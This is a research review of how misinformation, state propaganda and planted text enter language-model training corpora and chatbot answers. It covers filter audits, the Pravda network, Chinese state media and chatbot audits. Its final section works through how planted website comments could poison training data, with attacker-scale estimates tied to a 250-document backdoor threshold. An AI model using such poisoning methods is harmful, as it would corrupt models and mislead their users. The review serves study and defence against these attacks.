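WebText was the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2, and OpenWebText is a public imitation of it. Each contains about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText includes a page only if the post linking to it had a score of at least three, so Reddit's voters acted as a kind of quality filter. Because WebText came without web addresses, Gehman and colleagues found at least 2.3 million documents that appeared in both collections and used the addresses from OpenWebText.

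They then compared these addresses with published ratings of news sites' factual reliability. At least 272,000 of the shared documents, or about 12%, came from sites with a low or mixed rating. Users had posted links to at least 63,000 of the shared documents in subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that the company had banned or restricted. Some documents may be in both counts.

Neither number counts false articles, because the ratings apply to whole sites, and a site with a mixed rating publishes plenty of accurate stories. Someone in a banned forum may also have linked to an ordinary newspaper report. But both counts are minimums, because the ratings and Reddit records were incomplete. They show that selecting pages by Reddit votes let in a good deal of text from doubtful news sites. The 12% is not an estimate for Common Crawl, which doesn't choose its pages by Reddit votes.

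The 2021 paper gives another background figure that looks wrong, roughly 5.6 terabytes for the size of English Wikipedia. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a report on a language model for finance, describes a July 2022 copy with 24 billion tokens at 3.06 characters each, or about 73 gigabytes. The larger figure may include every old version of every article.

### Audits of later corpora

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used corpus of 365 million documents that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 data. Google's patent site supplied the most text, and Wikipedia and several large newspapers were among the top 25 websites. Up to about a tenth of the patents were probably machine translations, an early example of the machine-written text that has since become much more common.

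Dodge and colleagues did not rate the websites for reliability, so their audit has no count of unreliable news sites. They recommended that anyone who builds a web corpus report which domains the text came from. With such a list, an outsider could repeat Gehman and colleagues' comparison for any corpus.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) suggests that the balance of sources may be getting worse before any filter runs. It found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file use it to bar at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. A quarter of the reputable sites bar more than ten. Reputable sites rapidly added restrictions over the study period, from September 2023 to May 2025. Crawlers that obey the files will therefore lose more reputable news than misinformation. The study measured permission to crawl, not the contents of a corpus, and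 older crawls may still contain pages from sites that now block crawlers.

*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) examines FineWeb, one of the newer corpora. The researchers had a language model label individual lines by quality, then trained a smaller classifier on the labels. Offensive or inappropriate lines were hard to tell apart from other kinds, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of defining "offensive". Luccioni and Viviano's detectors had much the same problem in 2021. The classifier also tends to label bad lines as clean, but the researchers prefer that error to discarding good text.

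These studies leave open how much of a current corpus comes from unreliable news sites, and how much of that material the filters remove.

### What current filters select for

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built FineWeb from 96 crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how its developers chose some of the rules. They compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, and turned the clearest differences into 16 possible filters. Then they trained small models on the output of each filter and kept the three that raised benchmark scores the most. These drop a page if:

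- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines; or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

A conspiracy theory written in full paragraphs passes all three.

FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version of FineWeb that keeps pages that seem useful for teaching. The developers asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to grade 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5. The grading instructions covered relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not accuracy, though Llama 3 might still have given some false pages lower grades. The developers then trained a smaller program to imitate the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

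Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared filters more systematically, by training otherwise identical models on what each filter kept. The winner was a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of words. Its positive examples were instructions written for chatbots, with their answers, and popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. Its negative examples were random web pages. The resulting corpus, usually called DCLM, keeps the top 10% of pages. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the results were:

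| How pages were selected | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Similarity to instructions and explanations | 30.2 |

PageRank scores a page by the links that lead to it, so it roughly measures the page's standing on the web. Using it made the models slightly worse. This result counts against using a site's standing in place of a check on its contents, although the benchmarks measure ability, not honesty. In a separate test with larger models, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the positive examples. The benchmark score fell from 41.0 to 35.7, which helps explain why developers have moved away from Wikipedia as the standard of good text.

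Dolma 3's classifier is similar. *Olmo 3* gives an example in which the pipeline discards the lowest-ranked 40% of pages on a topic. The pipeline ranks each page only against others on the same topic, so it compares fluent political propaganda with other political pages, many of them badly written. When Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through these filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% when the pages had their original comments.

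The filters used for Dolma 3, FineWeb and DCLM do not check whether a page is true. But developers favour filters that raise scores on tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions. This indirectly favours accurate text to some extent, because a model trained on a corpus full of wrong chemistry would presumably score badly. The effect should be much weaker for local news, recent events and rumours about living people, which exam questions rarely cover.

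Hate speech can also get through filtering. According to FineWeb's documentation, a significant number of documents could still be toxic because the developers tried to exclude such material only by blocking web addresses.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Stricter filtering can remove the writing of minorities along with the abuse aimed at them. The best-known evidence comes from C4, whose makers deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed about 30 million documents. They grouped a sample of 100,000 of them by subject, and only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

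Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These labels are uncertain because they came from a model built on tweets and US census data, and Dodge and colleagues did not know who wrote the pages. Still, a gap this wide is hard to dismiss as labelling error. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive.

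Dodge and colleagues concluded that developers should not use word lists to filter web text. They argued that whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and why, and that models trained without the text these lists remove will work less well for the people who write that way.

One reply is that the fault lies with a crude list and that better filters would avoid it. FineWeb and Dolma 3 block adult sites by address, which spares a medical page that uses a listed word. But a filter with no list of forbidden words can have a similar effect. The FineWeb developers measured how well their models predicted tweets in two dialects, again using perplexity, where lower is better:

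| Training data | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 247 | 99 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 575 | 192 |

Choosing educational pages made the models worse at both dialects, as expected for informal writing, and widened the gap between the dialects from a ratio of about 2.5 to about 3.

Others would leave the text in and correct the model afterwards. Gehman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. Given harmless opening words and 25 attempts to continue them, the original model produced at least one toxic passage 48% of the time. Further training on non-toxic documents cut this to 23%, while blocking a list of slurs and swearwords cut it only to 43%. Correction after training helps, but it leaves a lot of abuse, which harms the people it targets. The further training also needs a program to decide which documents are toxic, and Gehman and colleagues warn that the one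 they used, Perspective API, tends to overrate the toxicity of text by Black authors.

Developers may be able to filter misinformation differently, by judging the publisher rather than the wording. A list of unreliable news sites would not penalise a dialect directly. However, reliability ratings cover only some outlets. If a developer accepted only sites with good ratings, most small community publications would be excluded. Blocking only sites with bad ratings would keep those publications but let in any propaganda site that nobody had rated yet.

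## State propaganda in Common Crawl and in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. Its operators keep adding new domains, so any blocklist soon goes out of date. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in 2025. The network is separate from Pravda.ru, a Russian site with a similar name.

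### What the Pravda network publishes

The Pravda network's sites carry almost no original reporting. Software collects posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media, translates them, and publishes them on sites for particular countries or subjects. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, lists TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT as the five largest sources in March 2026. The network published in more than 80 languages on more than 150 sites. The EU restricts several of the five sources, so the copies help their articles get around sanctions.

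In February 2026, for example, twenty of the sites reported a phone call in which President Zelensky supposedly told the Belgian prime minister that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The story came from a local Belgian radio station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. Posts about the call appeared in eleven languages. Removing duplicates from a corpus would leave the translations in, because they share almost no wording with the original.

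Estimates of the network's output differ. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published more than 3 million articles a year, or roughly 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, estimated about 6,000 a day for 2024 and up to 23,000 a day in May 2025, according to Pulse-Z. The total had passed 6 million by November 2025, according to ISD's *Link by link* (2025).

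Few people seem to read the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the network's English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, against 14.4 million for RT.com. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The American Sunlight Project, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, found that the sites had no search function and scrolled unreliably. It concluded that their likely audience was software and named the tactic "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with propaganda so that language models will repeat it.

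This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The most quoted statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow who runs fake local news sites. He told a Moscow round table in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but he does not speak for TigerWeb. The company may simply want to rank well in search engines, which would explain the search optimisation that Viginum found, or to make banned outlets available to European readers again.

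ISD found 919 outside sites that linked to articles from the Pravda network between July 2024 and July 2025. It checked one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81% of these pages treated the article as credible, including pages at The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Only 3% properly explained where the article came from. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how Wikipedia editors have cited the network too. Each of these links should raise the network's priority with Common Crawl's crawler, even when the linking page debunks the article.

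### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, found 37 articles from the network's English-language domain in all of Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes part of this growth to the site's robots.txt file, which points crawlers to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages. With a sitemap, a crawler can collect articles that no other page links to. Most news sites have one, so its presence isn't suspicious, and it doesn't explain why the crawler's visits increased so sharply in November 2024. DFRLab thinks the domain had probably risen in the crawler's ranking, which would fit with the links that ISD found. Even so, the site was publishing articles much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

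The 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the archive. Even if they had all been in one crawl of 2 billion pages, they would have made up 0.002% of it, or one page in 50,000. The 40,000 is a running total, though, and the dozen or so crawls from that year together hold about 25 billion page captures, which lowers the share to about one in 600,000. The count excludes the network's sites in other languages, which usually have less competing text.

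Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports a much larger figure of nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl data for 2024 alone. It also found a higher rate of them in the high-quality part of Nemotron, an Nvidia dataset, than in the low-quality part. These numbers probably include a lot of ordinary journalism. Two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and both Ukraine and Slovakia have well-known news outlets called Pravda. The data also starts in 2013, years before the network began by most accounts. Brandizzi estimates that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda. If most of the others came from real newspapers, that would help explain the higher rate in Nemotron's high-quality part.

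### What Llama had memorised

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had passed from the archive into Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. If a model continues a long passage almost word for word, that passage was almost certainly in its training data.

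| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on supposed US "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures from 2023 | Nearly the same text |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media under other names | Pages without any article text | No match |
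| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary, also carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Nearly the same text |

Common Crawl did not capture the articles on the Glassbridge news pages because its crawler does not run JavaScript. The server sends an almost empty page with a JavaScript program, and the article appears only when a browser runs that program. The press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, so the crawler could read them.

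The 17 captures may have left a trace when the 10,000 pages did not because models memorise a passage mainly when it appears many times in their training data. On a site with 10,000 different articles, each may appear only once or twice. Meta also removes duplicates and filters its data, so the 17 captures may not have become 17 training copies. The test can show that a text was in the training data, but not which website it came from. The model could have learned the RT article from reposts elsewhere, and the press release from PR Newswire, which distributed it.

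The failures are harder to interpret, because Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger site, or the model may have trained on it without memorising it. A model can absorb a claim from pages that it cannot recite. The fact that a model can recite an RT article also does not mean it will say the laboratories exist when asked, and DFRLab did not report asking Llama this.

The same test has not been done for Pravda. Llama's training text ends in December 2023, and eleven months later Common Crawl still held only 37 of the network's English articles. Repeating the test would require a newer base model that is both very large and public, and developers rarely release one. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore well supported for the RT article, but for Pravda the audit shows only that the pages are in Common Crawl.

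### Why the share within a topic matters

DFRLab also predicts that the 40,000 articles will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but a better argument is that some subjects have little other coverage. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents includes 200 that mention a rumour about a laboratory in Armenia, and 120 of those come from propaganda sites. Those 120 are a negligible part of the corpus but 60% of the documents that mention the rumour. DFRLab did not measure such shares for Pravda, but other researchers have measured them for official state media, which supply far more text.

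Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for the web addresses of state media outlets. Both corpora have already gone through filtering, so whatever the researchers found had survived it. They found 118 million articles. The English part includes 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times the number of English Pravda articles in Common Crawl. (Both counts cover many crawls and can include the same article more than once.)

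State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. Outlets under government control supplied 39% of these state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC supplied the rest. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers. The exact figures depend on how outlets are labeled. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 status to every year, but with the 2022 labels the share rises from 33% to 82%. Government control is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the controlled group includes Al Jazeera and Voice of America.

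State media supply a much larger share of pages in small languages, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% of the Russian. Some of this text is valuable. The 6.8% share for Māori comes entirely from independent broadcasters, and without it models would have less Māori text to learn from.

On a single topic, one country's state media can publish far more than another's. Li, Haider and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state media with 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. In most of the ten topics they identified on Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the factual statements. Russian articles said the peninsula had "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones said Russia had annexed it. A model would also be trained on other countries' newspaper coverage of Crimea, which the comparison leaves out.

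### Chinese state media and what models say about China

The most thorough research on state media in training data concerns China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for official wording, rather than official websites, in CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl that has 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared the corpus with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app (counts from Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*).

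For every document, they counted each run of five consecutive words. They then compared two documents' counts, *a* and *b*, by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 0 if the documents share no five-word runs and 1 if their run counts are identical. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents with 100 distinct runs each would reach 0.2 by sharing 20, so a match may be a full reprint or an article that quotes a long official passage.

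About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched Chinese state-coordinated media. That is 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for terms connected with the Communist Party's plenums, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page that accompanies the study.

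Li, Haider and colleagues searched by web address and found that state outlets supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. The corpora differ, but the search method probably explains much of the gap, because Chinese newspapers and websites widely reprint official text. A developer who blocked the state outlets' own addresses would miss those copies.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an older and smaller Meta model, on Chinese documents. After training on as few as 6,400 state media documents, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. Scripted news changed the answers most, followed by other state media and then general Chinese text, so the extra Chinese alone is unlikely to explain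 the effect. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

The experiment is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers, but its conditions were more extreme than those of normal training. The model received the propaganda in one concentrated batch at the end of its training. In a normal corpus, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and the developer would then train the model further to shape its answers.

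The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their training data is secret. The researchers gave five models the first halves of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state media and 1,000 from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as the ordinary ones. *Memorization Evidence*, another page that accompanies the study, reports higher rates for newer models. Official phrases recur in many speeches and articles, so a correct completion doesn't show where a model learned the phrase.

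Nine people also compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of the comparisons, and found no meaningful difference for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries, models' answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this last result is a correlation. Ordinary people in such countries may also write more cautiously about their rulers. The researchers measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true.

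### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Chatbots can also pick up propaganda from the web while they answer, and researchers have published very different figures for how often this happens.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put each claim to the chatbots as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

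Its numbers support the narrower conclusion that at most 37% of the answers that repeated a claim linked to Pravda articles. The 33.55% comes to 151 answers, while only 56 answers linked to those articles, and some chatbots included such links when they debunked a claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may also have influenced some false answers that showed no link.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and ran a smaller test in April 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

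The researchers attributed the Pravda links to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026 by the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), seems to contradict this. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71% of its 128. GDI deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

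In another audit, *Talking points*, ISD's Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted how often chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in answers about the war. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test by the British think tank Demos that used 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company.

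| Audit | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, three wordings, ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, four chatbots | 5% confirmed the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions, five languages, four chatbots | 18% cited a Russian state-linked source |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 claims, three languages, five models | 17% endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate |
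| GDI | Questions on data voids, two models | About 70% repeated the claim, even if they then disputed it |

### Why the figures differ

Differences in scoring explain much of the gap between 5% and 70%. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model named the source and cast doubt on the claim. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Of the claims they repeated, Claude presented 28% as true and Mistral 48%, according to GDI. Multiplying these shares by the repetition rates gives about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. These are the figures to compare with Alyukov and colleagues' 5%.

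The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. All of GDI's questions concerned data voids, while some of the questions from Alyukov and colleagues concerned claims that journalists had debunked many times. GDI's percentages measure how these models handle the hardest subjects, and would be far too high as estimates for questions about the war in general.

The wording of a prompt also affects the answer. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the app had never been available in Ukraine, and six of ten chatbots went along with the premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Maristany de las Casas compared wordings directly and found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded support for a fixed opinion. Two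 thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malicious, so its average should be higher than the rate an ordinary user would see.

The averages also depend on which chatbots are tested. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda links, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, which is another reason not to treat false answers as a measure of Pravda's influence. OpenAI objected that the Demos test used a retired model that was available only to developers.

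All of these samples are small. Alyukov and colleagues' 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so replacing one question could change the result by several percentage points. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence. If GDI repeated every question that often, its 128 answers per model covered only 16 questions.

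Alyukov and colleagues present data voids and grooming as competing explanations, but they can both be true. Their results suggest that plentiful good coverage keeps Pravda out of the answers, and a flood of propaganda would work best where there is little else to find. They reply that Pravda republishes everything and does not concentrate on neglected subjects. That is a fair point about the operators' intentions, but a network can fill a gap without aiming at it. Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's audit, argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propaganda exploits such gaps. The two sides now disagree more about how worried people should be than about the mechanism.

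### Blocking sites and filling gaps

GDI tested a blocklist by giving Claude 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but other pages evidently carried the same claims.

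Blocklists often miss copies on other sites. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site, although Alyukov and colleagues still found Copilot linking to the Pravda sites in late April. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's repost of an RT article about Ukrainian war crimes when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

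Li, Haider and colleagues gave four models state media articles and asked them who owned disputed territories. The models' answers varied less between languages when the articles came from every country with a claim than when they came from only one. But the answers also agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that journalists report more on neglected subjects and that search engines warn users when a query falls into a data void. Reporting can fill some gaps, but newspapers will rarely publish a story saying that a village was not captured. For claims like the one about Volnoye, a warning that only Russian state sources report the event is more practical, and a chatbot can already give one, as Claude did.

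## False claims planted in website comments

The Pravda network publishes on its operators' own domains, so a developer who knows those domains can block them. But comment sections let strangers add text to other people's websites, which developers have no reason to block. Common Crawl stores an article and the comments beneath it as one page, and the usual filters keep or drop the whole page. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published an estimate of how often a planted comment would reach a training set this way. They also trained small models to test how such text affects a model.

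### From a comment form to a training set

Graf and colleagues found comment software on 372,883 pages in 100 archive files from Common Crawl's December 2025 release. On 84,429 of those pages, or 3.4% of all pages in the sample, visitors could comment without creating an account. WordPress, a program that runs many blogs and small websites, accounted for nearly four fifths of these open forms.

The researchers posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites or their users. They simulated the comments instead and passed the pages through the steps that produced Dolma 3. On a private WordPress site with standard settings, they confirmed that a posted comment shows up in the extracted text. (The test comment came from a user claiming to be Llama, who praised a post about hiking in Patagonia.)

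The text extraction program in this pipeline kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and about 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Starting from a million crawled pages, the numbers work out as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has an open comment form | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
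| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | 1,340 |

Multiplying 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 gives 0.13% of all crawled pages. Graf and colleagues also report 0.15%, which would require about 6.1% of pages to survive filtering. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Filtering removes far more pages than extraction does, but it would have removed most of them even without the planted comment. Unaltered pages had a survival rate of 7.2%, and the planted comment lowered that rate by about a quarter.

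### How many pages 250 documents would take

In experiments, Anthropic and others found that 250 documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. At a rate of 0.13%, it would take about 186,000 crawled pages to yield 250 surviving documents, or 167,000 at the higher rate. Only 3.4% of pages have an open comment form, so an attacker would have to comment on about 6,300 of the 186,000. Common Crawl's July 2026 release holds 2.14 billion pages, and about 73 million of them would have open forms if the same share applies there.

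Reaching 250 documents looks easy by this estimate, but that threshold comes from experiments with backdoors. It may take a different number of comments to make a model state a false claim as fact or recommend one brand over another.

The 0.13% is also about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. Earlier research on poisoning focused on Wikipedia and other well-known sources, but Graf and colleagues argue that comment sections expose much more of the web.

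Wikipedia's percentage, however, is a share of the documents left after filtering and deduplication, while the 0.13% is a share of everything crawled, most of which the filters discard. If 7.2% of crawled pages were kept, including every page with a planted comment, those pages would make up nearly 2% of what remained. But this assumes that somebody comments on every open form in the crawl. A comment also adds only a few sentences to a page that others wrote, whereas a Wikipedia editor can change any part of an article. The comparison is useful for showing how many pages strangers can write on, but it is little help in estimating how much influence they would have.

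### Why advertisements failed

Advertisements at first seemed a promising way to plant false claims, because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites through an advertising network without asking the sites' owners. In the same part of the archive, Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages, nearly four times the number of pages with open comment forms.

A crawler can collect comments but miss advertisements because their text is stored in different places. A WordPress site saves a comment in its own database and sends it to every visitor as part of the page, so the crawler receives it with the article. An advertising slot, like the Glassbridge news pages, stays empty until a browser runs a program. The slot's program holds an auction and fetches the winning advertisement from another company's server. In Common Crawl's copies, 92.9% of the slots were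 therefore empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

A crawler that runs the programs does little better. Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser and found that 75.9% of the slots now held an advertisement in a separate frame, which browsers keep apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by advertisers.

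The researchers left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a publisher sells and places itself. These can be ordinary text on the page, so they might well end up in a web corpus, but a buyer would need each publisher's agreement.

### Spam protection and other pipelines

The 3.4% figure probably overestimates the share of pages where a stranger's comment would appear. Graf and colleagues identified open forms from each page's archived code, which doesn't show whether the site filters spam on its server or has a moderator who approves comments first. If such protection stopped nine in ten comments, the final rate would fall from 0.13% to 0.013%, and it would take 63,000 attempts for 250 documents to survive. Nobody has measured the true figure, and doing so would mean posting on real sites.

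The survival rates also come from a single pipeline. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extraction programs on the same web pages and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that survived the filters, 61% survived with only one of the three programs. FineWeb, DCLM and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC each use a different one of these programs, so a comment that reaches one corpus may not reach another. Commercial developers' crawlers and filters may differ even more.

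Deliberately planted text has already entered Common Crawl by another route. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers endless nonsense or text with deliberate mistakes. They found 564 distinct documents from such programs in Common Crawl's January to June 2026 crawls, and one page from early 2025 in FineWeb. These findings confirm that the filters Graf and colleagues worry about can let planted text into a released corpus. However, the pages were whole pages on sites run by the programs' own developers, so they don't show how often planted comments would get through.

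According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (June 2026), moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum say sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly posting there so that AI chatbots will pick up the posts. Posts like these could influence a chatbot through retrieval long before they affected its training.

### What planted text did to small models

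For their training experiment, Graf and colleagues chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company for reasons such as comfort, safety or cost. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing.

The researchers trained models from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, in five sizes from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then gave each model instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations that teaches a model to answer questions like a chatbot. These conversations contained no planted text.

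The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer favouring, say, Citroën with the probability it gave to the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference should choose the planted favourite about half the time, and models trained without planted text chose it 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the average increase over those clean models across the three pairs, in percentage points.

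| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the largest model trained with 0.1% planted text chose the planted favourite 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for its clean counterpart. Instruction tuning removed most of this shift, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

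The small remainders in the two largest models probably don't mean anything. With three pairs and 20 test questions for each, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. A real effect would probably also increase with the amount of planted text, but the remainders don't. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift after tuning was 2.3 points at the lowest rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest.

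The planted text in the table was written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which few real comments resemble. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 0.1% rate with the same kind of content written as plain sentences. The largest model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 afterwards, so tuning left no measurable preference in the case closest to a real comment.

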